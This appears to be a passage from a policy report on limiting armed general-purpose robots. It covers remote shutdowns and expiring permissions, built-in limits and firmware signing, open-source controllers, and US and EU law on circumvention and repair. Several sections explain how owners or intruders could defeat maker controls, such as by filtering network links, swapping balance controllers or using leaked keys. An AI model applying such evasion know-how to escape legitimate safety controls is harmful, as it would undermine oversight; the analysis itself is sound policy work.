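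Some wrongful stops are avoidable. The robot can warn its owner a week before the permission runs out, and the maker can let owners download a signed permission to a phone or memory stick and carry it to a robot that has no signal. The maker can still refuse to renew permission for a robot whose serial number it has linked to misuse. Owners would also need a way to renew if the maker closed down, for example through an outside body that holds a copy of the signing key.

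### Stolen harvesters in Melitopol

The best-known remote shutdown of machines seized by an enemy happened in Ukraine in 2022. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that Russian troops had emptied Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol. They took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each, and drove some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The owners tracked the machines by satellite positioning to the village of Zakhan Yurt. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely.

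The whole account comes from one contact in Melitopol, whom CNN left unnamed for safety reasons. DW and other outlets repeated it from CNN, so their reports add little evidence. The contact did not say whether the dealer or Deere locked the machines. CNN wrote that the thieves could not use any of the equipment, but the contact spoke only of harvesters. *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022), an article in the farming press, reported that only some of the machines had been disabled.

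If the account is right, remote disablement can work across a border and a front line, but the conditions in this case were unusually good. The dealer knew exactly which machines were missing and clearly had the right to have them disabled. With an armed robot, the person holding it is usually its lawful owner, and the maker may have only a video as evidence. A robot dog is also easier to hide than a harvester, because a thief can put it in the back of a car and keep it out of reach of any network.

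The lock did not bring the machines back. According to the contact, the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to try to bypass it, and could still have sold the harvesters for parts. Disabling the harvesters remotely reduced their value to the thieves and delayed any use of them. A robot maker can expect about the same effect against a determined owner with technical help.

### Locked trains in Poland

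The Polish manufacturer Newag allegedly used a lock against the lawful owners of its Impuls trains, which several regional railways use. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the contract for mandatory maintenance on eleven Impuls trains belonging to the Lower Silesian Railways, and by spring 2022 it was finishing the first, according to London Reconnections. Trains that SPS had serviced then would not run, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out why.

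Dragon Sector reported in late 2023 that the trains' software contained conditions for locking them. Woźniak's *Newag admits* says that some trains locked when their satellite position was inside areas that covered independent workshops, and that another condition was standing still for more than 21 days. One train, numbered 31WE-015, locked on 21 November and 21 December each year and unlocked on the first day of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. Rollingstock World also reports a lock after a million kilometres, when mandatory maintenance fell due. Poland's national computer emergency team judged the findings credible.

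Newag denies that it installed any such function. It has suggested that competitors tampered with the software, and in a white paper Newag (2025) argued that it could not be held responsible for anomalies caused by unauthorised interference with its control systems. But in its copyright suit against SPS and Dragon Sector, for about €1.4 million, the company stated that the researchers had installed no modified software, which makes it difficult to blame them for the locks. Woźniak also quotes a manager at another operator, who told a parliamentary meeting that these trains were the only ones of its 23 types of vehicle to have shown the problem. SPS prepared a counterclaim for the lost running time, and the antitrust authority and prosecutors took up the case.

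The trains could lock without a network because the conditions were in their own software. A robot maker could also write limits that work offline, but owners could not easily tell a deliberate lock from a fault, just as railway companies thought for months that their trains were broken. A maker that can disable robots without explanation could use that power against independent repairers or customers who stop paying for a service plan, and call it a malfunction. To prevent this, a stopped robot should at least display that its maker has stopped it and why.

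The case also shows that skilled people can remove a lock. Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings rather than the programs, because changed programs would have needed new certification before the trains could carry passengers. It therefore did not unlock 31WE-015, whose lock depended on the calendar. The owner of a robot dog seldom needs approval to run altered software, so a certification requirement usually would not protect a similar lock on a robot.

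### The Norwegian bus test

Owners can also guard against a shutdown in advance. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, examined the connections of two electric buses inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter published the findings in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

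Yutong could reach the bus's battery and power control system over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose problems. In theory, it could also use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, so VDL had no comparable access, but it also could not fix a security flaw in the bus remotely.

Ruter's methods for isolating a Yutong bus would also block a robot maker's stop command. The bus was easy to isolate because its critical systems had only one connection to the outside world. According to Bus-News, removing the SIM card cuts that link immediately. Ruter also began building firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals, so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. A robot owner could similarly filter the robot's network connection to block a stop command. Signing the command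 would prevent the owner from altering it but would not ensure its delivery. An expiring permission would still work despite the filter, because the robot stops unless it receives a fresh permission.

Ruter called the present a window of opportunity, because the next generation of buses will have more closely integrated systems that are harder to isolate. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruter would also set stricter security requirements for the buses it buys. General-purpose robots raise the same conflict. Closer integration would make a maker's restrictions harder to evade, but it would also leave hospitals, factories and police forces less able to protect themselves from the maker. Careful public buyers may insist on being able to isolate their robots, which is also what a misuser wants.

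### The same channel in the wrong hands

The bus test concerned what a manufacturer might do with its access, but in 2025 and 2026 security researchers repeatedly showed that outsiders could get similar access to robots.

Unitree's Go1, the inexpensive robot dog that someone had already armed by 2022, had an undocumented remote access channel. *CVE-2025-2894 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that the channel could give the manufacturer, and anyone else with the right key, complete remote control of the robot. The entry recommended that owners disable the service. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that outsiders could use it to watch customers around the world. Unitree's statement, printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, called it a vulnerability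 and blamed hackers who had illegally obtained a management key. Unitree therefore had the technical means to stop a connected Go1, but so did the people who obtained the key.

In September 2025 researchers disclosed another flaw, which let an intruder take complete control of Unitree robots and could spread from one robot to the next. According to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an intruder could also secretly prevent a robot from accepting new firmware. That would block Unitree's repairs and any shutdown sent as an update. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May and published after it stopped replying in July. Unitree later said it had completed most of the fixes. In December 2025 another team told a conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, that it had found a way to take over any Unitree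 G1 humanoid connected to the internet.

Early in 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller when a flaw in DJI's systems gave him access to other people's Romos as well (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (DroneDJ, 2026) puts the number at about 7,000 robots in 24 countries. He could have watched live video, listened to sound and mapped the homes' floor plans. He reported the flaw, and DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries.

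DJI repaired the main flaw without any action by owners. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January, had since deployed updates, and had no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. A second flaw remained open at first, according to TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo*. DJI also pointed to the Romo's three security certifications. These would give an owner limited reassurance, because the main flaw was in the system that checked who could reach which robot, and even a secure robot will carry out a bad command if the maker's own system approves it.

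A maker can reduce the danger by limiting what the enforcement channel can do. Stopping a robot doesn't require access to its camera, files or steering, so a channel that carries only a stop command exposes much less than the Go1's did. An intruder who took over the channel could still stop every connected robot at once. Permissions that expire unless renewed reduce the exposure further. Someone who broke into the maker's server without the signing key could only block renewals, and with 30-day permissions the maker would have weeks to restore the service before most robots stopped. This is another reason not to make the period very short.

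These measures don't help against a government that can give orders to the maker. The American agencies behind the July 2026 listing of foreign robots made a separate finding on power inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The FCC quoted their warning that foreign firms could "turn off the inverters". The agencies thus treated the ability to switch off a product as a security threat in itself, although the same ability would be useful against armed robots under the 2022 pledge.

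Silvio Revelli, who runs the robot company Volta, argues that what matters most about a connected robot is who can give it instructions, with what credentials and under which country's law. In *Every connected robot is a dual-use device*, he compares buying one to handing over a steering wheel. His company sells robots that meet the standards he recommends, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. But it applies to American makers as well as Chinese ones. A European police force with a fleet of Spot robots depends on a company that must obey American court orders and sanctions.

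### Who may order a shutdown

Lawmakers are already debating similar powers over AI systems. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI "kill switches" leave it unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Proposals to stop robots remotely raise the same questions, along with how an owner can challenge a shutdown.

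The maker is the obvious candidate to decide when a robot should be switched off, because it has the keys, can recognise its own products and can act within minutes. A court order may take days, during which someone with an armed robot could hurt people. But the maker is also a party to the dispute. It has a reputation to protect, may sell competing repairs and services, and loses little if it wrongly stops a robot that has already been paid for. Boston Dynamics' terms for its Spot robot let the company decide by itself that a customer has used the robot as a weapon, and leave the customer to sue afterwards.

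Police or a regulator with the power to switch off robots would have public authority and, in most countries, some duty to justify their decisions. But they could abuse the power, for example by stopping a robot that journalists or protesters were using to film them. A foreign police force might also ask a maker to stop a robot in another country. Makers would then have to judge whose orders to follow, as telephone and internet companies already do with requests for customer data.

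The evidence required should depend on how long the stop lasts and how much it shuts off. A brief emergency stop is easy to reverse, so a clear video matched to one serial number might be enough. Permanently ending a licence can make property worth tens of thousands of dollars useless, so the maker should have to prove the misuse to someone independent. Video alone is poor proof, because a toy gun can look real and AI tools can produce convincing fake footage. A partial shutdown would do less harm if the maker is mistaken. For example, the maker could cut power to the payload connector but leave the robot able to walk, although this would not stop a gun with its own battery.

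A workable rule could let the maker stop a robot for, say, 72 hours if it immediately notified the owner and attached its evidence. The stop would lapse unless a court or regulator where the robot is located confirmed it. Makers would publish how many robots they had stopped and how many stops had been overturned. The robot's controller could enforce part of this rule by accepting a longer stop only if both the maker and the court or regulator had digitally signed it. An intruder or a foreign government would then need both signing keys to keep a robot switched off past the limit.

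Each of these safeguards has a drawback. Getting two signatures takes longer than getting one, and few countries have an authority ready to answer at night. The temporary stop also assumes that the maker can reach someone, but the maker may not know who bought a cheap robot second-hand. A notice on the robot's screen or in its app, with a number to call, would reach whoever has the robot.

### The law on disabling goods someone else owns

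Few legal rules address a maker that disables a robot it has sold and been paid for. In a related case, Article 9 of the US Uniform Commercial Code allows a lender with a security interest in business equipment to disable it after the borrower defaults, provided this causes no breach of the peace. A maker that has been paid in full has no loan to protect, but it could try to write a security interest into the sale to secure the buyer's promise not to arm the robot, since the code allows security for promises other than payment. This would be unusual, and a court might not enforce a shutdown on that basis.

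Without such a right, the maker relies on the owner's consent. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to send a command that intentionally damages a computer "without authorization", and damage includes making a system unavailable. A robot's controller is a computer, so the dispute would depend on whether the maker had authorisation. The first buyer of a Spot gave it by accepting clause 11.1. A second-hand buyer has accepted no terms, so a maker that stopped that buyer's robot would have to argue that it was only withdrawing its own software licence, or that the first buyer's consent still counted, and either argument could fail. A maker can avoid the problem by having each new owner register and accept the terms.

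European courts have been wary of remote locks even where the supplier had a contract. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down a standard clause that let a company renting out electric car batteries block recharging after it had ended the rental. The court objected that the clause forced consumers to sue to get their cars working again. In *Rubicon Computer Systems v United Paints*, England's Court of Appeal held that a supplier that put a time lock on a computer system during a payment dispute had violated the buyer's right to quiet possession. Both disputes were about money, and a court would probably have more sympathy for a maker that had switched off an armed robot. But it could still object to a clause that let the maker act without notice or left the owner to sue.

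The owner may also have a right to remove a lock. In *Top System* (case C-13/20), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, even by disabling a function. The buyer may do so only as far as necessary and must respect any contract terms on how to make corrections. In the Polish train case, Newag argued that this ruling did not protect Dragon Sector because the researchers had identified no error and repaired nothing. Woźniak replies that a train that will not move is broken to its operator.

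A robot maker could make Newag's argument with more justification. If a controller stops an armed robot because the robot's permission has expired, it is working as designed and as the owner was told, so the stop is hard to call an error. If an unarmed robot stopped because the maker's server had failed, its owner would have a much better claim to disable the check.

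## Built-in limits and open-source controllers

A limit built into the robot needs no contact with the maker, unlike a remote stop, because the robot's own software blocks the forbidden action. This works only if the software can detect the forbidden use and the owner cannot replace the software. Weapon bans are hard to build in because a robot's sensors register the weight of a gun but not that it is a gun. Replacing the software has also become easier, since researchers now publish code that can train a new walking controller for some commercial humanoids in minutes.

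### The layers of a robot's control system

A legged robot's control system has layers, each of which turns instructions from the layer above into more detailed ones for the layer below. When an operator uses an app to send the robot forward at walking pace, the programming interface passes that speed to the balance controller. The controller calculates target positions for the joints, typically 50 times a second. Motor drives, the electronics beside each motor, then supply the current that moves each joint towards its target.

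| Layer | Limits that can sit there | What replacing the layer removes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Registration of owners, stop commands, renewal of permissions | Everything that needs the maker's server, unless a lower layer still checks for it |
| Programming interface | Which programs and payloads may connect, and which functions they may use | Checks on programs and payloads |
| Balance controller | Walking speed, weight of the load, and place if the robot has its position | All of these, while the limits in the motor drives stay |
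| Motor drives and battery | Force, speed and temperature of each joint, and total power | The last of the maker's limits, though the owner needs altered firmware or new parts |

A limit binds only the software above it. Spot shows this well, because Boston Dynamics lets some researchers bypass the robot's own balance controller and command the joints directly. As Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* explains, the researcher's program sends each joint a target position, a target speed, a torque (turning force) and two multipliers called gains, ideally 100 to 333 times a second. The system then computes the torque that the motor firmware has to produce:

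torque = gain₁ × (target position − measured position) + gain₂ × (target speed − measured speed) + requested torque

If the first gain is 100 newton metres per radian and a knee is 0.2 radians short of its target, the first term is 20 newton metres. The robot caps commands that exceed its position or torque limits, and every command has an end time, so a crashed program cannot leave the legs running. Some makers offer less protection. According to *Joint Control*, from the Chinese company AgiBot, the equivalent channel on the company's X2 humanoid "has no timeout or fail-safe protection".

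Spot's caps survive a change of balance controller because they are in a lower layer, but they cannot enforce a weapon ban. Lower layers are harder to replace but have less information about what the robot is doing. A motor drive has data on one joint's position, speed and force, but none on where the robot is or what is on its back. Checking whether a permission has expired requires no information about how the robot is used, so a maker could put that check in the motor firmware, where a new balance controller would not remove it.

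### Signed firmware and secure start-up

An owner who can overwrite a robot's firmware can remove any limit in it, so makers sign firmware with a secret key, as they do stop commands. They sign a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. The matching public key is stored in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. Each time the robot starts, a small permanent program in the chip checks the signature on the next program, that program checks the one after it, and so on until the controller is running. If a check fails, the chip stops or loads a recovery copy. Engineers call this secure boot. Many chips also keep a version counter that can only go up, which prevents an owner from reinstalling an old signed version that lacks a newer limit.

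A valid signature proves that the software came from someone who holds the key and that nobody has changed it since. The software may still have flaws, and someone who finds one may be able to run their own code after the start-up checks have passed. The checks also fail if the secret key leaks, and makers do lose control of keys, as Unitree did with the management key for its Go1.

Secure boot protects only the chip that performs it, so an owner can remove the maker's checks by fitting a different computer. If the motor drives accept only signed messages, the owner would have to replace them too, which is expensive. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes an open-source humanoid whose computers and motors account for 90 per cent of the $6,000 cost of parts. A maker can thus raise the cost of evading a limit to nearly the price of another robot. Further locks would achieve little, because a determined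 misuser could buy or build a robot that has none.

### A camera and a gun of the same weight

Suppose a maker wants its robot dog to stop working when someone mounts a weapon on it. The balance controller does collect data about loads, because a robot that ignored them would walk badly. *An adaptive hierarchical control framework for quadrupedal robots in planetary exploration* (2025) estimates an added load from the forces on the feet. When the robot stands still, the calculation is simple:

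total mass = sum of the four foot forces ÷ 9.81

The distribution of force between the feet gives the horizontal position of the centre of mass. If a 32 kg robot's feet carry 343 newtons, the total mass is 35 kg and the load is 3 kg. If the centre of mass has moved 1.7 cm forward, the load sits about 20 cm ahead of the robot's middle (35 × 1.7 ÷ 3). The method cannot measure the height of the centre of mass in the robot's normal posture. A 3 kg camera and a 3 kg gun mounted in the same place would produce the same figures.

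Such estimates are improving. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to calculate the force on a Unitree Go1 from the robot's joint and motion measurements. In simulation, its average errors ranged from 1.44 to 2.83 newtons (about 150 to 290 grams), and a real Go1 walked with an 8.5 kg load. The training in *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) is also meant to help the estimator distinguish the load's mass from an outside push or pull on it. Such systems may eventually weigh a payload to within a few grams, but they will still measure only its weight and movement. A gunshot would jolt the robot, but so would a kick or a stumble, and a limit triggered by the jolt would act only after the first shot.

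A camera facing the robot's back could recognise some guns. But the owner could cover the camera or disguise the gun. The software would also have to distinguish guns from cordless drills and from the water-jet devices that bomb squads use on suspicious packages.

Checking the payload's identity works no better. On Spot, a device that uses the robot's services can register with an identifier and a secret, and Boston Dynamics' *Payload Registration* explains that someone must authorise it in the robot's web console before it can get its own access to the robot. Because the owner controls the console, this protects the owner from a stranger's device but does not protect the maker from the owner. Boston Dynamics' *Payload Developer Guide* also allows an inert object on the robot's back that uses neither its ports nor its network. *Payload Setting*, from the South Korean maker Rainbow Robotics,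 has the operator measure the load and type in its mass and position, so the robot's information is only as accurate as the operator's entry.

A maker could build its robots to accept only payloads that carry its digital signature, much as some printers reject other companies' cartridges. This would block the home-made sensors that laboratories and small firms attach, but not a gun with its own battery and trigger, which would need no electronic connection to the robot.

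Software can enforce limits on states that the robot measures, such as speed, weight or position, but the robot does not measure purposes such as intimidation. Makers can use a measurable state as a stand-in for purpose, but it is a poor one. A payload limit, for example, would not stop a person from intimidating someone with a robot that carries nothing, and it could block legitimate uses. Boston Dynamics' *Configuration Requirements* sets Spot's maximum total payload at 14 kg. Lowering it to 1 kg would keep most rifles off the robot, but it would also rule out Spot's own arm, which weighs 8 kg.

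### DJI's no-fly zones

Location is one of the easiest things to measure outdoors, and DJI's drones are a long-running example of a built-in limit on it. DJI introduced its geofencing system, GEO, in 2013, when few drone rules existed. The drone compared its satellite position with a stored map and would not fly into restricted zones. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* lists nuclear power plants, airports and wildfires among the areas covered, and DJI also names government buildings and prisons. A pilot with permission to fly in a restricted zone could ask DJI to unlock it.

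On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show the official map of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, and that former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". DJI had begun the same change in Britain and several European Union countries a year earlier.

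DJI gave several reasons in a follow-up article. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none had required geofencing in the decade since its introduction. DJI's old map of airport zones followed an international standard and did not always match the FAA's. The blocks also delayed lawful flights. The FAA runs an automated service that can approve a flight near an airport at once, but pilots, including those in police and fire services, still had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to review the request.

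There is little evidence on whether the blocks prevented accidents, partly because a prevented accident leaves no record. DJI stated that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it published no figures and had an interest in defending its decision. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, cited "substantial evidence" that geofencing had improved safety, according to The Day After AI's *DJI Ends Geofencing*. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) connected the change with a DJI drone that struck a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles, but the collision happened on 9 January, four days before the change, so the warnings cannot have caused it. If anything, the collision shows that the old system did not stop every flight into a closed area.

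The blocks probably worked best on careless pilots who did not know they were near an airport. Pilots who wanted to evade them could, and by 2017 a Russian company was selling modifications that removed the limits.

DJI's experience shows that even a limit based on something measurable, such as location, involves judgement. A drone can calculate that it is over an airport, but not whether its pilot has permission to fly there. DJI had to employ people to decide this, and their delays became a reason to drop the system. A robot maker that blocked certain places would need similar staff, and its robots often work indoors, where satellite positioning is unreliable.

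Pilots received the new map by connecting their app to the internet and accepting an update, so a drone whose owner never did this kept its old blocks. A limit stored on the machine stays in force offline, but any mistakes in the map also remain until it is updated.

### How much of the robot an owner can change

Robots differ in how many of their layers the maker opens to owners.

| Degree of openness | Examples | What the owner can replace |
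|---|---|---|
| Closed robot with an interface | Spot as normally sold | Programs that give the robot tasks |
| Joint-level access | Spot with a research licence, Unitree's education models, AgiBot's X2 | The balance controller as well |
| Fully open design | Arcadian, Berkeley Humanoid Lite, ToddlerBot | Everything, though bought-in motors contain their supplier's firmware |

Boston Dynamics' *Concepts* describes how programs on a tablet, laptop or attached payload send requests over a network to services running on an ordinary Spot. The programs can direct the robot and read its sensors, while the company's own software keeps it balanced. The joint-level interface requires a special licence, which Boston Dynamics sells in its *RL Researcher Kit* along with a simulated model of the robot. The company asks buyers to contact its sales team, so it can question anyone who wants to replace the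 balance controller. Its terms of sale require these customers to acknowledge that joint-level programming may make the robot behave unexpectedly.

Unitree takes a more open approach. It publishes its developer kit for anyone to download and supports it on the education versions of its robots, which cost more than the basic ones. The companies also differ on research data. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes research using both Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid and a Unitree G1. The team plans to release its G1 data but cannot release the Atlas data, which are proprietary.

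Fully open designs have no manufacturer in the usual sense. *Arcadian* (Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues, 2026) provides drawings, parts lists, assembly instructions and software for a humanoid that stands 1.11 metres from shoulder to ground and costs about $6,800 to build. Builders print most of the custom parts on desktop 3D printers and reinforce them with aluminium plates. The robot needs no custom firmware, and its walking software runs on an ordinary small computer. The motors, from the Chinese supplier Damiao, include their own drives. Only a supplier of such parts could impose a use restriction that the builder could not delete.

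*Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes a cheaper design, a 3D-printed humanoid with open embedded code and hardware costs under $5,000. These machines are still less capable than good commercial robots. ToddlerBot is 56 centimetres tall and weighs 3.4 kg. Arcadian's tests of its arms covered only simple handling tasks under remote control. For now, someone who wanted to misuse a robot would get a more capable one by buying a commercial model.

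### Training a new walking controller

Until recently, replacing a humanoid's balance controller took a specialist team months of work. Many teams now train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. A computer simulates thousands of copies of the robot at once. Each copy earns points for moving at the requested speed and loses points for faults such as falling. The program varies the floor's friction, the robot's mass and the strength of random pushes so that the controller still works when the real robot differs from the simulated one. The team then copies the trained neural network onto the robot.

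Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, did this for the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, a humanoid from another Chinese company. They work at Amazon, not for either manufacturer, and published their code. Training took 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. They needed fewer than ten scoring rules, while earlier projects often used more than twenty. With four larger processors, they also trained the G1 to follow human movements, including a dance of more than two minutes.

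Robot makers supply some of the training tools themselves. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), a project on humanoids for industrial safety, trained a G1 with Unitree's published framework and reported speeds of up to 2 metres a second, with a typical speed error of 0.08 metres a second. *Booster Lab* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), written partly by the maker's employees, also reports reaching 2 metres a second on a real Booster T1. The robot stayed upright after being hit by a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 metres. The researchers had measured how the robot's motors perform and used the results in the simulation, which an outsider may find harder to do.

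A single controller can work on several robot models. Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, trained one controller on thousands of invented body shapes and ran it on seven real humanoid models that were not in its training. In one test, they commanded each robot five times to walk at 0.6 metres a second for ten seconds. Average speed errors ranged from 0.062 metres a second on a G1 to 0.131 on the Dobot Atom, or roughly 10 to 22 per cent of the commanded speed. In simulation, the general controller scored about 85 per cent as high as controllers trained for a single robot.

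These results come from specialists, but they show that a maker can no longer rely on the difficulty of making a robot walk to prevent others from replacing its controller. An outsider with joint-level access can quickly train a working substitute. If the maker locks that access, published training code helps only if the owner also gets past the lock.

Someone who wants to arm a robot rarely needs a replacement controller, because with the maker's own controller the robot can carry a 3 kg gun just as well as a 3 kg camera. Replacement controllers matter more for restrictions that software can enforce, such as forbidden places, speed limits and expiring permissions.

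### The case for open controllers

Researchers have the most immediate need for open controllers. Shen and colleagues complain that manufacturers often limit laboratories to the functions in their programming interfaces and block access to the motors and electronics, so nobody outside the company can study or improve them. Researchers could not have used the training methods above on real robots without joint-level access.

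Owners need open designs and software when a robot's maker closes or stops supporting it. K-Scale Labs, an American start-up that published the designs and control software for its K-Bot humanoid, shut down in late 2025. Anyone who has those files can still build or repair the robot. The owner of a closed robot whose maker shut down would depend on whatever spare parts and signed updates the maker had left.

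Open software also lets outsiders look for security flaws and repair them. Buyers of Unitree's Go1 had no easy way to find its undocumented remote channel. With full control of the software, owners could in principle have fixed the later Unitree flaw themselves when the company stopped replying to researchers. A hospital or police force that wants to confirm a robot sends no recordings abroad can check far more thoroughly if it can read the code.

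Any owner of a fully open controller can delete any limit in it. How much this matters depends on which limits the maker could have enforced with a closed controller. Openness weakens a weapon ban only slightly, because closed controllers cannot recognise weapons either. It weakens expiring permissions more, because the owner can remove the expiry check.

As a partial compromise, Spot's research interface lets researchers replace the balance controller but keeps the caps on each joint. Other makers could do the same and keep only the motor firmware signed. This would protect the machine and people nearby without giving the maker much control over what the owner does.

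### American law on breaking locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids selling or distributing tools for doing so. Blizzard won part of its case over game bots under this section. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and wilful violations for profit can be crimes.

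Spot's terms forbid the buyer to reverse engineer the robot, and UBTECH's policy forbids users to "maliciously modify safety mechanisms or functional limits". Unlike these documents, section 1201 also binds second-hand owners.

The US law against breaking digital locks may not cover a particular robot lock. The lock must control access to a copyrighted work, and a signature check that only stops new software from running may not control access to the maker's program. Courts also disagree on whether breaking a lock is unlawful when no copyright infringement follows. The Ninth Circuit held in the Blizzard case that it can be, but the Federal Circuit had held in 2004, in *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, a dispute over garage door openers, that the circumvention must have some connection to infringement. Under the Federal Circuit's view, an owner who bypassed a limit on where their own robot can operate,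 in order to use it in a forbidden building, would have a good defence. An owner who installs a new controller through the maker's official joint-level interface does not break a lock under either view.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention. The set adopted in October 2024 runs until October 2027 and includes several for repair:

- **Consumer devices.** Owners may break locks to diagnose, maintain or repair devices "primarily designed for use by consumers".
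- **Vehicles.** The exemption covers land vehicles, including farm machines, and boats. It extends to "lawful modification" as well as repair.
- **Medical devices.** Owners may get past locks for diagnosis, maintenance and repair.
- **Commercial kitchen equipment in shops and restaurants.** This was new in 2024. Campaigners had asked for an exemption covering commercial and industrial equipment in general, but the Librarian granted only this part.

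A humanoid sold for the home would probably count as a consumer device. Spot probably would not, because Boston Dynamics sells it as an industrial robot and forbids unstructured home use. A refinery that had to break a lock to repair its Spot would therefore have no clear exemption, while the owner of a household robot would have one.

The consumer exemption doesn't allow an owner to remove a working use restriction. The rule defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, and a robot that blocks certain actions by design already meets those specifications. The owner has a better claim when the robot stops only because the maker's server has failed, as under the European *Top System* ruling.

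Another exemption protects good-faith security research, including much of the work that has exposed flaws in robots. None of these exemptions permits anyone to distribute circumvention tools, because Congress gave the Librarian power only over the ban on the act of circumvention. Owners may therefore have the right to unlock a device, but few have the skill to do it themselves.

### Repair laws and locked parts

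State repair laws give owners rights against the maker but no defence against copyright claims. New York's law requires makers of many digital electronic products to supply owners and independent repairers with parts, tools and manuals. It excludes products sold only through business or government contracts, so it would probably cover a humanoid robot sold in an online shop but not a robot sold only to industry. The law does not require makers to provide a way to override security features.

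Oregon went further in 2024 by restricting parts pairing, in which software ties a component to one particular machine. For covered consumer electronics made since 2025, a maker may not use pairing to stop an otherwise working replacement part from functioning. This rule could conflict with built-in limits meant to survive a change of controller. If a maker programmed each motor to accept commands only from the original computer, that would also block a replacement computer from an independent repairer. The maker could avoid the conflict by letting repairers register genuine replacements without its approval.

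The European Union's repair directive, which member states had to apply from July 2026, bars makers of listed products from impeding repair through contracts, hardware or software unless they have legitimate and objective reasons. The list includes washing machines, phones and welding equipment but not humanoids or robot dogs. If legislators add robots, makers will have to show that their locks serve safety or another legitimate aim. A lock that also steers customers to the maker's workshop will be harder to justify.

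### Open-source licences and weapon bans

Makers of open-source software cannot use the licence to forbid weapons. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, requires that a licence not restrict anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", so a licence that banned armed robots would not qualify. The rule lets people combine programs from hundreds of sources without checking whether each author approves of their work. Supporters also argue that authors would never agree on which uses to forbid.

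Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a common open-source licence, requires a company that ships covered software in a consumer product to give buyers the keys they need to install a modified version. A maker that used such software in a household robot's controller could not lock owners out of changing it. Much robot software, including most of the Robot Operating System (ROS), is under more permissive licences that lack this requirement.

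Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS, could still sign the 2022 letter against arming general-purpose robots because the letter restricts what signatories do, including their support for others who arm robots, but does not restrict their software licences. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) presented the letter as a statement of policies the organisation had followed since it began. Open Robotics can refuse contracts to build weapons or requests to help with them, but it cannot withdraw ROS from a weapons maker that follows the licence.

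Some ROS developers doubted the pledge. In a forum thread about TechCrunch's story on the paintball-armed Spot, one contributor pointed to ROS-M, a military version of ROS, and wrote that the consortium behind it treated Open Robotics as a partner. Another said that buyers of a Clearpath robot sign no promise to avoid military use, although Clearpath also signed the letter. These are claims by individuals, and a partnership on military software need not involve weapons. The post *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization* compares ROS developers to early drone makers who preferred to ignore the military uses of their products. The criticism matters because the letter does not define "support", which could mean only direct help with a weapon or could also include maintaining software that an army is known to use on armed robots.

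Authors who want to forbid certain uses can choose a behavioural-use licence, which lets people copy and change the work but prohibits listed uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one in 2022. The licence forbids, among other things, using the model to harm minors or exploit vulnerable groups. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. Such a licence could ban armed robots, but software released under it would not count as open source.

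Some robot software already carries similar limits. The Boston Dynamics AI Institute (2024), a research organisation separate from the robot maker, released files under a licence that closely follows a standard open-source text but allows use only for "non-commercial research purposes". This would stop a company from selling armed robots that use the software, but would not clearly stop a military academy from studying such robots.

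A court may treat the restrictions in a behavioural-use licence, like the weapon ban in Spot's terms, as only contractual promises. The duty to pass on the restrictions is easier to enforce, because distributing copies is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. It is also unclear whether American copyright, which protects only human authorship, covers a trained controller, since a training program produces the millions of numbers in it. Even if it does, a robot owner who dislikes the terms can independently train another controller from open-source code, and the copyright in the restricted controller would not cover the new one.

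## Export licences and checks on end use

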